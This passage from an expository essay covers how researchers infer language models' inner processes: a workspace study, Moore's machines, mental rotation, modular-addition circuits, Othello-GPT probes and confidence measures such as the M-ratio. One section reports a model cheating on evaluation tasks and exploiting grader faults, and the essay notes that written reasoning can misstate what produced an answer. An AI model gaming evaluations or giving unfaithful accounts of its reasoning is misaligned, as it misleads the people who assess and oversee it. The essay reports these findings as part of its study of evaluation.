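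Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any representation of a spider would have done as well. They used another method to find the model's representation of each intermediate idea, then divided it into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. So the model's answers depended mainly on the small part inside the J-space.

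Another experiment found a difference between deliberate tasks and routine ones. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The network must also have held the information that the text was Spanish somewhere else, in a form that guided the model's writing but not its answers about the language.

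The model could similarly break lines of text at about the right column without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how many characters the line contained, numbers did appear there. Changing those numbers changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing but can guess where an object is better than chance. In both cases, a system uses information it can't report. Someone who watched only the line breaks would know that the model tracked length, but could not tell whether it could report that length.

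The researchers also suppressed the strongest J-space patterns across a range of layers. In Anthropic's summary, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is evidence of a real division of labour within the model, though some results were less clear. In a test of whether one pattern could serve many purposes, replacing the pattern for a country, month, animal or number produced the answer that matched the replacement in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred when the original pattern was weak. The method also recognises only ideas named by a single token.

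### How much like a brain is it?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, found the resemblance impressive. They point out that the model's workspace holds a small selection of information, makes it widely available and supports deliberate reasoning more than routine processing. This arrangement developed during training without being designed by engineers, apparently because it was useful. Evolution and training may have reached similar solutions to a common problem, just as birds and bats separately evolved wings.

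Dehaene and Naccache also describe several differences. One is that in the brain, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing process called ignition. A picture shown too briefly produces a small response that dies away, while one shown slightly longer can set off sustained activity across much of the brain. In later experiments, the model's middle layers similarly settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, but it is still unclear whether this is the same process.

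The capacities may also differ. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, while about 25 patterns can be active in the J-space at once. But many of these patterns are aspects of the same idea, and a later analysis found only about six separate ideas at a time. When the researchers asked the model to keep an idea in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately.

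The brain is also thought to share information through special nerve cells with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. Brain activity circulates, so a person can keep a thought going without speaking. In a language model, activity passes through the layers once for each token, and the model can extend its processing only by generating more text and taking it back in as input. But it can retrieve its internal representations of earlier text almost perfectly, which people can't do.

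All of these experiments were on language models, so they compare the models with a theory of how the brain works, not with brains themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the theory. They also chose the J-space because it contained what the model could say, so its connection with verbal reports is partly a result of how they defined it. The connection with silent reasoning is more surprising, because the definition didn't require it. Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings using a model with publicly available weights, as reported in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

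If the theory is right about people, the brain and the model share a broad organisation. Sharing an organisation is more than computing the same function, but the two may still follow different steps, just as two companies can both have a noticeboard that every department reads and still do their accounts differently.

Having a workspace does not amount to metacognition either. A pattern for "spider" represents an animal, so it belongs to a first-order process even if the model can report it. Some patterns, however, seem to describe the model's own activity. When the researchers told a model to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". When a model failed to keep a forbidden idea out of its J-space, "damn" appeared there. Dehaene and Naccache treat such findings as preliminary signs of self-monitoring.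 Gurnee and colleagues say that explicit representations of this kind are not the norm, and that the J-space may only make first-order information easier to use. The instruction itself could also have put "thinking" there without the model detecting anything about its own state.

### The biological view

Some philosophers and scientists think that comparing the computations of brains and computers leaves out what matters most. Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. He believed that brains produce minds through their particular biological powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that a simulated brain wouldn't necessarily have those powers.

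The strength of this objection depends on what the computer is simulating. A simulated storm isn't a storm, but a simulated calculator does add. If reasoning is more like addition, a machine that carries out the right process is reasoning, whatever it is made of. But even a perfect copy of the brain's computations might not understand anything if understanding is more like a storm. Searle thought it was, so his argument is about cognition as well as consciousness. Functionalists think he assumed this view of understanding when he needed to prove it.

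More recent versions of the biological view are mostly about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on being alive and having a body that must regulate itself to survive. He thought machines could be intelligent without being conscious. Block argued the same year that consciousness might require the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, not only the computations themselves. This is consistent with his earlier willingness to call Martians intelligent.

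Dehaene and Naccache regard most details of the brain's construction as irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious, while other theories tie consciousness to the brain's physical or biological properties. Experiments on the J-space can't settle this disagreement. As Gurnee and colleagues say, their results have no bearing on theories of the second kind. But we can't use those theories to determine whether a model reasoned its way to the number of legs on a spider, or whether its stated confidence depends on how reliable its answers are.

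### What each claim adds to the evidence from behaviour

The claim that brains and computers both compute adds almost nothing to an inference from behaviour to thought, because a pocket calculator computes too. It is a reply to the view that no machine could reason even in principle.

If a model and a person computed the same function, the model would respond as the person does even in untested situations. This would be useful to know, but the evidence that they compute the same function is mainly behavioural, so the claim can't independently confirm what the behaviour seems to show. The claim also looks false for the models that Quattrociocchi and colleagues tested, which tended to remain confident about news sources when people became less sure.

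Shared steps or representations would add much more, because we could then use what we know about people to interpret the model. But they would have to be relevant to the question. A model could represent the words in a sentence the way a brain does and still produce "I am 90% sure" by a process that no person uses. The comparisons with brain recordings are mostly about understanding language, and the J-space experiments are mostly about reasoning and reporting. To support a claim about metacognition, researchers would need to find a process in the model that tracks whether the model's own answers are right, and show that the brain has one that works similarly.

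If computers were built like brains, Hyslop's argument from similar causes would apply to them, and the objection that consciousness needs biology would be removed. Present computers aren't built like brains. For someone who accepts functionalism about reasoning, this difference makes it less likely, before anyone has examined a model, that it reasons as we do, but the difference would matter little once researchers had shown that the model follows the relevant steps.

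## What behavioural experiments can and cannot reveal about inner processes

The simplest way to test whether a model follows the relevant steps is to give it inputs and record what it does. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that this method has a limit, however careful the experimenter is.

Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* is about a sealed box with a fixed number of internal states. Each input moves the box to a new state or leaves it in the same one, and the state determines the output. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a box, there are other boxes that would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in some further experiment.

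A finite number of tests can rule out some inner mechanisms but not all of them, as two simple machines illustrate. Each has one button and one light. Machine A shows green whenever someone presses the button. Machine B contains a counter, and shows green for the first nine presses and red on the tenth. An experimenter who stops after nine presses cannot tell which machine they are testing. If the light stays green for a hundred presses, they can rule out machine B, but not a machine that first turns red on press 101.

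It helps the experimenter to know the maximum number of states the machines can have. If two machines have at most n states each and ever behave differently, some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs will show the difference. For machines with one button and at most 20 states, 39 presses are enough. With two buttons, however, there are about 550 billion sequences of 39 presses, and the experimenter might have to try nearly all of them, resetting the machine each time. Nobody could test a language model this way, because it has far more possible inputs and states. The experimenter has to use other knowledge, such as the memory limits that made a complete lookup table an implausible explanation.

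### The same answers by different steps

Moore's machines eventually behave differently, but two systems can also give the same answers forever while working differently inside, like the child who adds in columns and the child who counts up. In the 1970s, psychologists were arguing about whether people store mental images in a form like pictures or like sentences. John Anderson's *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) replied that behaviour depends on both a representation and the process that operates on it, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

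Suppose one theory holds that people keep a picture in mind and change it by a process T. A rival theory holds that they keep a description. Let f be a rule that turns any picture into a description without losing any detail. The rival theory can then match the first by using the process

T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

This process turns the description back into a picture, applies the transformation T, and turns the result into a new description. If you imagine your kitchen with the table moved to the window, the picture theory and the description theory predict the same answers to every question about the new layout. Anderson concluded that psychologists could not decide between them without decisive physiological evidence.

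Critics, including Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth, answered him the following year. Such a mimic has to convert between formats, which takes time and memory. If a detailed picture takes longer to rebuild than a simple one, the mimic should slow down on detailed scenes even when the original theory predicts no delay. Someone could rescue the mimic by supposing that its other operations are faster, but the extra speed would have to cancel the delay in every condition. A theory that needs so many adjustments is less plausible, even though no experiment has strictly refuted it.

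### What response times can show

The best-known use of timing is in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. They showed eight people 1,600 pairs of line drawings of objects, each made from ten cubes joined face to face. Half the pairs showed the same object from two angles, and the rest showed mirror-image objects that no rotation could align. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

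When the two drawings showed the same object at the same angle, people took about one second to answer. The time then rose in a straight line, by about one second for every 60 degrees between the two views:

response time ≈ 1 + angle / 60

People took about two seconds to compare two objects whose orientations differed by 60 degrees, and about four seconds at 180 degrees. We would expect this if they imagined one object turning at a steady speed until it matched the other. If they had compared descriptions that leave out the viewing angle, such as "four cubes, then a right-angled bend", the angle should have made little difference. Response time also rose with angle at about the same rate whether the object turned in depth or in the plane of the page. Turning an object in depth changes the flat drawing much more, so people seemed to be rotating a representation of the solid object.

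Lynn Cooper tested the idea further in 1976. She measured how quickly each person could mentally rotate a shape, then asked them to imagine one turning and interrupted with a test shape. People answered fastest when the test shape was at the angle their imagined shape should have reached by that moment. This is good evidence that the imagined shape passed through the angles in between.

Neither experiment shows that the representation is a picture. A list of coordinates, updated a few degrees at a time, would also take longer for larger angles. Pylyshyn suggested that people in imagery experiments generally may know how long real movements take and reproduce those times when asked to imagine moving something. The results still rule out several theories that would have predicted the same answers, which is more than behaviourists thought such research could do.

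By 1971 behaviourism was losing its hold on psychology. Konigsberg cites the psychologist George Miller, who dated the symbolic start of the "cognitive revolution" to 11 September 1956. That day, Miller, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented work at the same meeting at MIT. Three years later, Chomsky published a hostile review of B. F. Skinner's book on language. Experiments on timing then let psychologists test claims about inner processes using the public, repeatable measurements that behaviourists demanded. Shepard and Metzler used such measurements to estimate the speed of a process they could not observe directly.

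Psychologists also met Anderson's problem in practice. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to remember a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, and Sternberg concluded that people checked the digits one at a time. James Townsend later showed that a system checking all the digits at once could produce the same steady increase if it had to divide a limited capacity among them. Distinguishing the two took further experiments in which they would produce different results.

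Response time is harder to use with language models, because the network does about the same amount of calculation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers treat the length of this text as the equivalent of human response time. Shah and colleagues warn that a longer text doesn't necessarily mean the model did more of the process under study. The written reasoning can also leave out what led to the answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached.

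Another method is to compare rival explanations of a long series of choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee against a computer program that adapted to their choices over 150 rounds. A player could repeat choices that had been rewarded, or could track how often the employer inspected. A more sophisticated player would also consider how the employer would react to the player's own choices. Given the same history of play, these strategies often lead to different moves, so the researchers could calculate which one best predicted each group's choices. The most sophisticated strategy best predicted the choices people made.

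The researchers also told some models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. With this instruction, the average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 per round. Its predictions were less accurate than guessing, so its payoff must have improved for some reason other than skill at anticipating its opponent. Someone who saw only the payoffs could have missed this. However, the method compares only the strategies that researchers think of, so the best of them could still be wrong.

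### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can check what they infer from a small neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Some of the clearest results come from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. From the answers alone, an observer could tell that the network was no longer relying only on memory, but not how it was working out the sums.

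By examining the network's weights and activations, the researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represented a number a as a/113 of a full turn, storing the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combined the two angles A and B using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar formula gives the sine. The network needed no separate step for wrapping around, because a turn of 370 degrees ends in the same place as a turn of 10. It scored each possible answer by how closely that answer's angle matched the total. On a single circle, the numbers on either side of the right answer scored almost as well, so the network used five circles, with the numbers spaced differently around each, and only the right answer scored highly on all five.

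*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that other networks learned a different method for the same task. Which method a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from one token when processing another. The paper calls the method based on adding angles the "clock" and the other the "pizza", in which a network averages the positions of the two numbers to get the midpoint of the line between them.

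To add 8 and 6 on a clock face, the clock method adds their angles, 240 and 180 degrees, to get 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The pizza method uses the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies towards seven o'clock. The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards one o'clock, directly opposite seven. All the pairs that add up to 2 have halfway points on the line through one and seven, which crosses the clock face like a cut through a pizza. The network gets the answer by working out which cut the halfway point is on.

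The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but their halfway point is the centre, where all the cuts meet, so it doesn't identify the sum. The networks in the study added modulo 59, which is odd, so no two positions were exactly opposite. Nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal, and the networks compensate by using several circles.

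This weakness gave the researchers one way to tell the methods apart, because a pizza network's score for the right answer depends much more than a clock network's on how far apart the two numbers are. The researchers also calculated how a tiny change in the network's representation of either number would affect the scores. The pizza method adds the two representations, so changing either has the same effect. The clock method multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

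Only the calculation about tiny changes requires access to the inside of the network. A tester who could see the score for every possible answer could look for the effect of distance without that access. The networks gave the same final answers, but their behaviour differed in some details.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later found that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In both kinds of network, each group of artificial neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. It can be correct to call the two methods the same or different, because the networks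 share a general strategy but carry out part of it differently. Anyone who says that two systems "use the same process" therefore needs to say how detailed a description they mean.

### Looking behind a score

Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that AI researchers should uncover the mechanisms that produce high scores instead of pursuing the scores. Evaluators already ask how models get their scores, but usually without examining the network itself.

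In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs and automated tests check their fixes. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so some correct fixes might have come from memory. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

A June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows how much the interpretation of a success can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same behaviour gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable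 with its current tasks.

A final result alone often won't show that a model cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the program that marks the task. Evaluators also need to know what the model did along the way. The commands it runs and the files it opens are still behaviour, so evaluators can learn a good deal about how it got a result without examining its activations.

### Why failure can mislead too

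OpenAI's audit also found faulty tests that marked correct repairs as wrong. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark.

A fair test can also fail to bring out an ability. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar of English. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. A model that has learned only to continue text may not answer in the format a test requires, even when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair if people get instructions and practice questions while the model gets neither.

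Nanda's network is a clear example of hidden competence, because for part of its training it contained a method that would have solved the sums it was getting wrong. The researchers disabled different parts of the network at various points in training and found that this method, which adds angles, had taken shape before the network did well on unseen sums. Its accuracy on those sums rose only later, as training removed the memorised answers.

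Something similar happens in language models. Beckmann and Queloz discuss research that identified a group of components which correctly processed the form of a logical argument. Other components responded to whether the argument's statements were plausible, and sometimes overwhelmed the correct result. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with an absurd premise, such as "All vegetations are institutions." People also tend to judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, but we don't infer from this that they have no grasp of logic.

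The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, since an enthusiast can blame any failure on the test. Blaming the test is more convincing if it leads to a prediction. If the answer format caused the failure, the model should succeed when the format changes and the problem stays the same. Someone who still credits the model with the ability after several such changes have made no difference is no longer relying on evidence.

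### Three levels of evidence

van Duijn and colleagues divide the evidence about a model's abilities into three levels. Behavioural evidence concerns what the model does, representational evidence what information its activations contain, and mechanistic evidence whether the model uses that information.

They illustrate the levels with a test in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. At the behavioural level, a researcher asks the model where Maxi will look. "The blue cupboard" is the right answer, but the model may have seen the story in training, so the researcher can vary the story. If the cupboards have transparent doors, for instance, the answer should change to "the green cupboard", because Maxi can see the chocolate there. At the representational level, the researcher checks whether the model's activations represent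 where Maxi believes the chocolate is separately from where it really is. At the mechanistic level, the researcher changes the representation of Maxi's belief from blue to green and checks whether the model now answers that he will look in the green cupboard.

A common way to look for information in activations is to train a probe, a small program that tries to detect it. The simplest kind calculates

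score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe adds up the weighted activations, as the regressions that predict brain activity do, and then adds b. Researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples until the score is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent, then test the probe on new examples.

Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers applied this method to Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players turn over each other's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. The model was never given a board or the rules, but it suggested legal moves even in games whose openings were missing from its training data. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the state of each square from the model's activations.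 Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%.

That result left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might compute the state of the board from information about the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes succeeded if they were trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A simple probe can compute much less, so this is better evidence that the model had already computed the state of the board.

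But a model may contain information that it never uses. Both teams therefore altered the model's representation of the board, for example by changing the owner of a disc. The model then output moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which is strong evidence that it used the representation to choose its moves. A tester who could see only the moves could not have done this experiment. The evidence is narrow, however, because an Othello board has only 64 squares and the model seemed to rely less on the representation near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough.

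Changing activations can mislead in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was itself the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but not how much it does at ordinary strength. An extreme change may also put a network into a state it would never otherwise enter. Experimenters can make random changes of the same size for comparison, and studies of introspection need this control too.

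The researchers found the bridge pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations using a few active features. These features are easier to interpret than the activations, but they don't always match what the model uses. Some fail on new kinds of text, and others may be artifacts of the method.

Even an accurate account of one mechanism may leave out others that work alongside it. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92, while others compute that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. Combining these results gives the answer, 95. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text to general methods such as the one for modular addition. They think the general methods should count as a kind of understanding, because they connect many separate facts through one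 principle. They also argue that broad success cannot show whether a model relies on such principles or on many shortcuts. That is true of a total score, but tests on unseen sums did show when Nanda's network stopped depending on memory.

Research on mechanisms requires access to a model's weights, so most of it has used small models and narrow tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the behavioural evidence on self-knowledge as growing. They describe the representational and mechanistic evidence as sparse, and found almost none of it for models acting as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks.

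## Confidence as a test of metacognition in people and language models

Much of the behavioural evidence on self-knowledge comes from confidence ratings. In a typical experiment, a person briefly sees two clouds of dots, says which one contains more, and then rates their confidence from 1 to 4. After hundreds of trials, researchers can check whether the person was more confident when they were right.

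In 1911 the psychologist Henmon reported that confidence and accuracy generally rose together, but that confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Later research largely agrees, according to *How to measure metacognition*. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy depends partly on how hard the task is and how readily the person claims to be sure, so psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these influences.

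### From answers to d′

Signal detection theory assumes that each display gives the observer some internal evidence, represented by a number x. High values favour "right" and low values favour "left". Perception is noisy, so similar displays produce different values of x, which form a bell curve. Displays with more dots on the right produce a curve with a higher mean than displays with more on the left. The distance between the two means in standard deviations, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of display apart.

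Nobody can observe x directly, but researchers can calculate d′ from the answers. Suppose the observer answers "right" whenever x is above a cutoff k. The hit rate is how often they answer "right" when the right-hand cloud has more dots, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "right" when it doesn't. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, then

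z(hit rate) = mean for right-hand displays − k

z(false-alarm rate) = mean for left-hand displays − k

Subtracting one line from the other removes k:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, the two z values are about 0.99 and −0.99, so d′ is about 2.0. Another observer who prefers to answer "right" might have a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, which also gives a d′ of about 2.0. This observer sees the dots as well as the first but uses a lower cutoff for answering "right".

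### From confidence to the M-ratio

Confidence ratings can be judged by their calibration and their sensitivity. They are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They are sensitive if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is perfectly sensitive but very poorly calibrated. A language model that adds "90%" to every answer, and is right nine times in ten, is well calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

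Sensitivity depends on how well the person does the task. If they are only guessing, they get answers right by chance, and self-knowledge can't help them tell which ones are right. Researchers therefore compare a person's confidence with that of an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind each choice when rating confidence.

Suppose an ideal observer has a d′ of 2.0, a cutoff midway between the two means, and says "sure" whenever x is more than one standard deviation from the cutoff. It will be sure of 59% of its correct answers and 14% of its wrong ones. A real person with the same d′ might be sure of 59% of their correct answers but 26% of their wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce that pattern if its d′ were only 1.4. The person's meta-d′ is therefore 1.4, and

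M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7

According to *How to measure metacognition*, an M-ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for a person's choice was lost when they rated their confidence. A ratio of 1 means that none was lost.

### A perfect score without self-monitoring

The ideal observer doesn't need to examine its own thinking. The evidence that determines its choice also shows how likely the choice is to be right. With a d′ of 2.0 and a cutoff midway between the means, the probability is

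P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

where |x| is the distance from the cutoff in standard deviations. A value just past the cutoff, at 0.1, gives 55%. A distance of 1 gives 88%, and a distance of 2 gives 98%.

A two-pan balance with a slightly sticky pivot could do the same. It tips towards the heavier of two bags of flour, and we can count a steep tilt as "sure" and a slight tilt as "unsure". If the pivot's errors follow a bell curve, as the theory assumes, the balance will have an M-ratio of 1, even though it doesn't represent anything about its own weighing.

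The M-ratio therefore measures how informative confidence is about accuracy, not whether a separate second-order process produced that confidence. A person who does monitor their own decisions, but imperfectly, might score 0.7, lower than the balance.

### How a second-order process could reveal itself

Fleming and Daw (2017) compared three mathematical models of confidence in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* to find out what would distinguish the two kinds of process. In the first-order model, the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence rating, as in the balance. In the postdecisional model, the observer adds evidence that arrives after the choice. In the second-order model, choice and confidence rely on separate but related samples of evidence. The observer then uses the confidence sample and the choice itself to estimate how likely the choice is to be right, much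 as they might judge someone else's answer.

Suppose a woman answers 84% of trials correctly and has just pressed "left". Her confidence sample favours "right" by odds of 7.4 to 1. But her choice is also evidence, and given her 84% accuracy, it favours "left" by 5.3 to 1. If the two samples have independent errors, the combined odds are 7.4 / 5.3, or 1.4 to 1 in favour of "right". Her confidence in her own answer should be about 42%, so she should suspect a mistake.

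A first-order observer could never conclude that its own answer is probably wrong. It gives whichever of two answers its evidence favours, so its confidence in that answer can't fall below 50%. People, however, often notice their own errors in simple laboratory tasks, and do so quickly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal of the error at around the time the person responds. The postdecisional model can also detect errors, because later evidence can contradict the choice. But Fleming and Daw point out that evidence arriving piece by piece may not explain how people detect errors so fast.

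The second-order model also predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before, because the choice is itself evidence. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people saw a word and decided whether it solved an anagram they had studied. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the group that rated confidence after deciding. Fleming and Daw made their prediction before they learned of this result, which makes the prediction more impressive. The result isn't decisive, though, because people who rated their confidence later may also have had longer to think about the word.

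*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes another sign of separate evidence. In earlier work by the same researchers, the stimulus features that explained people's accuracy differed from those that explained how well they judged their own accuracy.

As a task gets easier, people usually become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors. All three models predict this pattern, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. In the first-order model, an error on an easy trial usually happens because noise pushed the evidence just past the cutoff. The evidence for the wrong answer is therefore weak, so confidence is low.

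An M-ratio above 1 suggests that the subject used evidence for the confidence rating that it didn't use for the choice. Fleming and Daw say that they often see such scores in experiments, and both the postdecisional and second-order models can produce them. But the score could also be an estimation error. The second-order model becomes the first-order model if its two samples are identical, and then no confidence rating could distinguish the two models.

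### How good are the measures?

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six existing datasets. To check whether the measures were valid, Rahnev made the confidence ratings less informative on a few trials, lowering confidence by one point if the answer was right and raising it by one point if it was wrong. A valid measure should then fall.

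All 17 measures fell when Rahnev altered some of the trials. In a dataset of 70 people who each completed 3,000 trials, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of the trials altered, to 0.84 with 4% and to 0.72 with 6%. This shows that the measures respond to the link between confidence and accuracy, but not that they detect a second-order process, because the same alterations would also lower the balance's score.

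Many of the measures depended strongly on task performance. Meta-d′ rose sharply when the task was easier, with an average effect size of 2.47 (psychologists usually call 0.8 large). Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this dependence, and the resulting M-ratio fell only slightly on easier tasks, with an effect size of −0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, another common correction, worked less well.

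The measures also had high split-half reliability, meaning two halves of a person's data gave similar results. But most had poor test-retest reliability, so a person's score could be quite different when researchers tested them again. A single M-ratio is therefore weak evidence that someone is generally good or bad at judging themselves.

With few trials, noise can also easily hide a real difference. Across the 17 measures, altering 2% of the ratings lowered scores by an average of 1.04 standard deviations when Rahnev calculated them from 400 trials, but by only 0.35 when he used 50.

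### Evidence from the brain

If people judge their own performance by a partly separate process, brain damage should sometimes impair that judgement more than the performance itself. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, describe studies from the 1980s that found this. Patients with amnesia remembered less than healthy people, but only those who also had frontal lobe impairment were unusually poor at predicting whether they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. In a 2014 study, damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their accuracy on a visual task but not on a memory task.

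Brain stimulation is a more controlled test, because researchers can choose where to apply it. In 2016 Chua and Ahmed passed a weak current through the scalp over part of the prefrontal cortex. People became better at predicting which answers they would recognise, but their performance on the memory task didn't change. In 2018 Shekhar and Rahnev used magnetic pulses. Stimulating one prefrontal area lowered people's confidence overall, and stimulating another area further forward changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

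These experiments are a partial answer to the claim that nobody can verify metacognition in another person. They are evidence that people's judgements of their own performance depend on brain processes that can fail or improve while performance stays the same. This evidence goes beyond what a person says and does, although researchers still need the person's ratings to detect any change.

The experiments show less clearly what those processes do. Brain damage might add noise when a person turns the evidence behind a choice into a rating, making the ratings less accurate without affecting the choices. Meta-d′ can't distinguish this from a change in how consistently the person uses the rating scale. Fleming and Daw report that, in a comparison by Maniscalco and Lau, a model in which confidence is a noisy copy of the evidence for the choice fit people's ratings better than models with two parallel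 streams of evidence. People's ability to catch their own errors is better evidence that they sometimes do more than report how strong the evidence for a choice is.

Researchers are also unsure where in the brain these processes occur. Friedemann and colleagues note that studies often link them to prefrontal areas, but that no single region appears consistently and researchers have not yet fully replicated the proposed division of labour among these areas.

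Researchers can also separate confidence from accuracy without intervening in the brain. Rahnev's 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, describes an experiment in which people looked at two overlapping patterns of stripes and judged which had the stronger contrast. When both patterns were strong, people were more confident but no more accurate. People also expect to remember words better when they are in large type, although type size has almost no effect on memory. Human confidence therefore depends partly on features of the task that are poor guides to accuracy.

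### Getting a confidence rating from a language model

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence without asking how confident it is. For a multiple-choice question, they can look at the probability the model gives to each option, or they can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, which is often the only convenient method when a company doesn't reveal the probabilities.

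In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers showed models a question with their previous answer and asked them to rate their confidence in that answer by choosing one of ten phrases. The phrases ranged from "No chance" (a probability below 10%) to "Almost certain" (above 90%).

An early study by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities models assigned to their answers were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe models that were fairly good at estimating whether their answers were correct, and that could be trained to predict, before seeing the options, whether they could answer correctly. These results were encouraging, but they do not necessarily hold for confidence expressed in words.

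### Overconfidence

Models usually overstate their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities these models give to possible next tokens separate right answers from wrong ones much better, so the models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence mostly leaves out.

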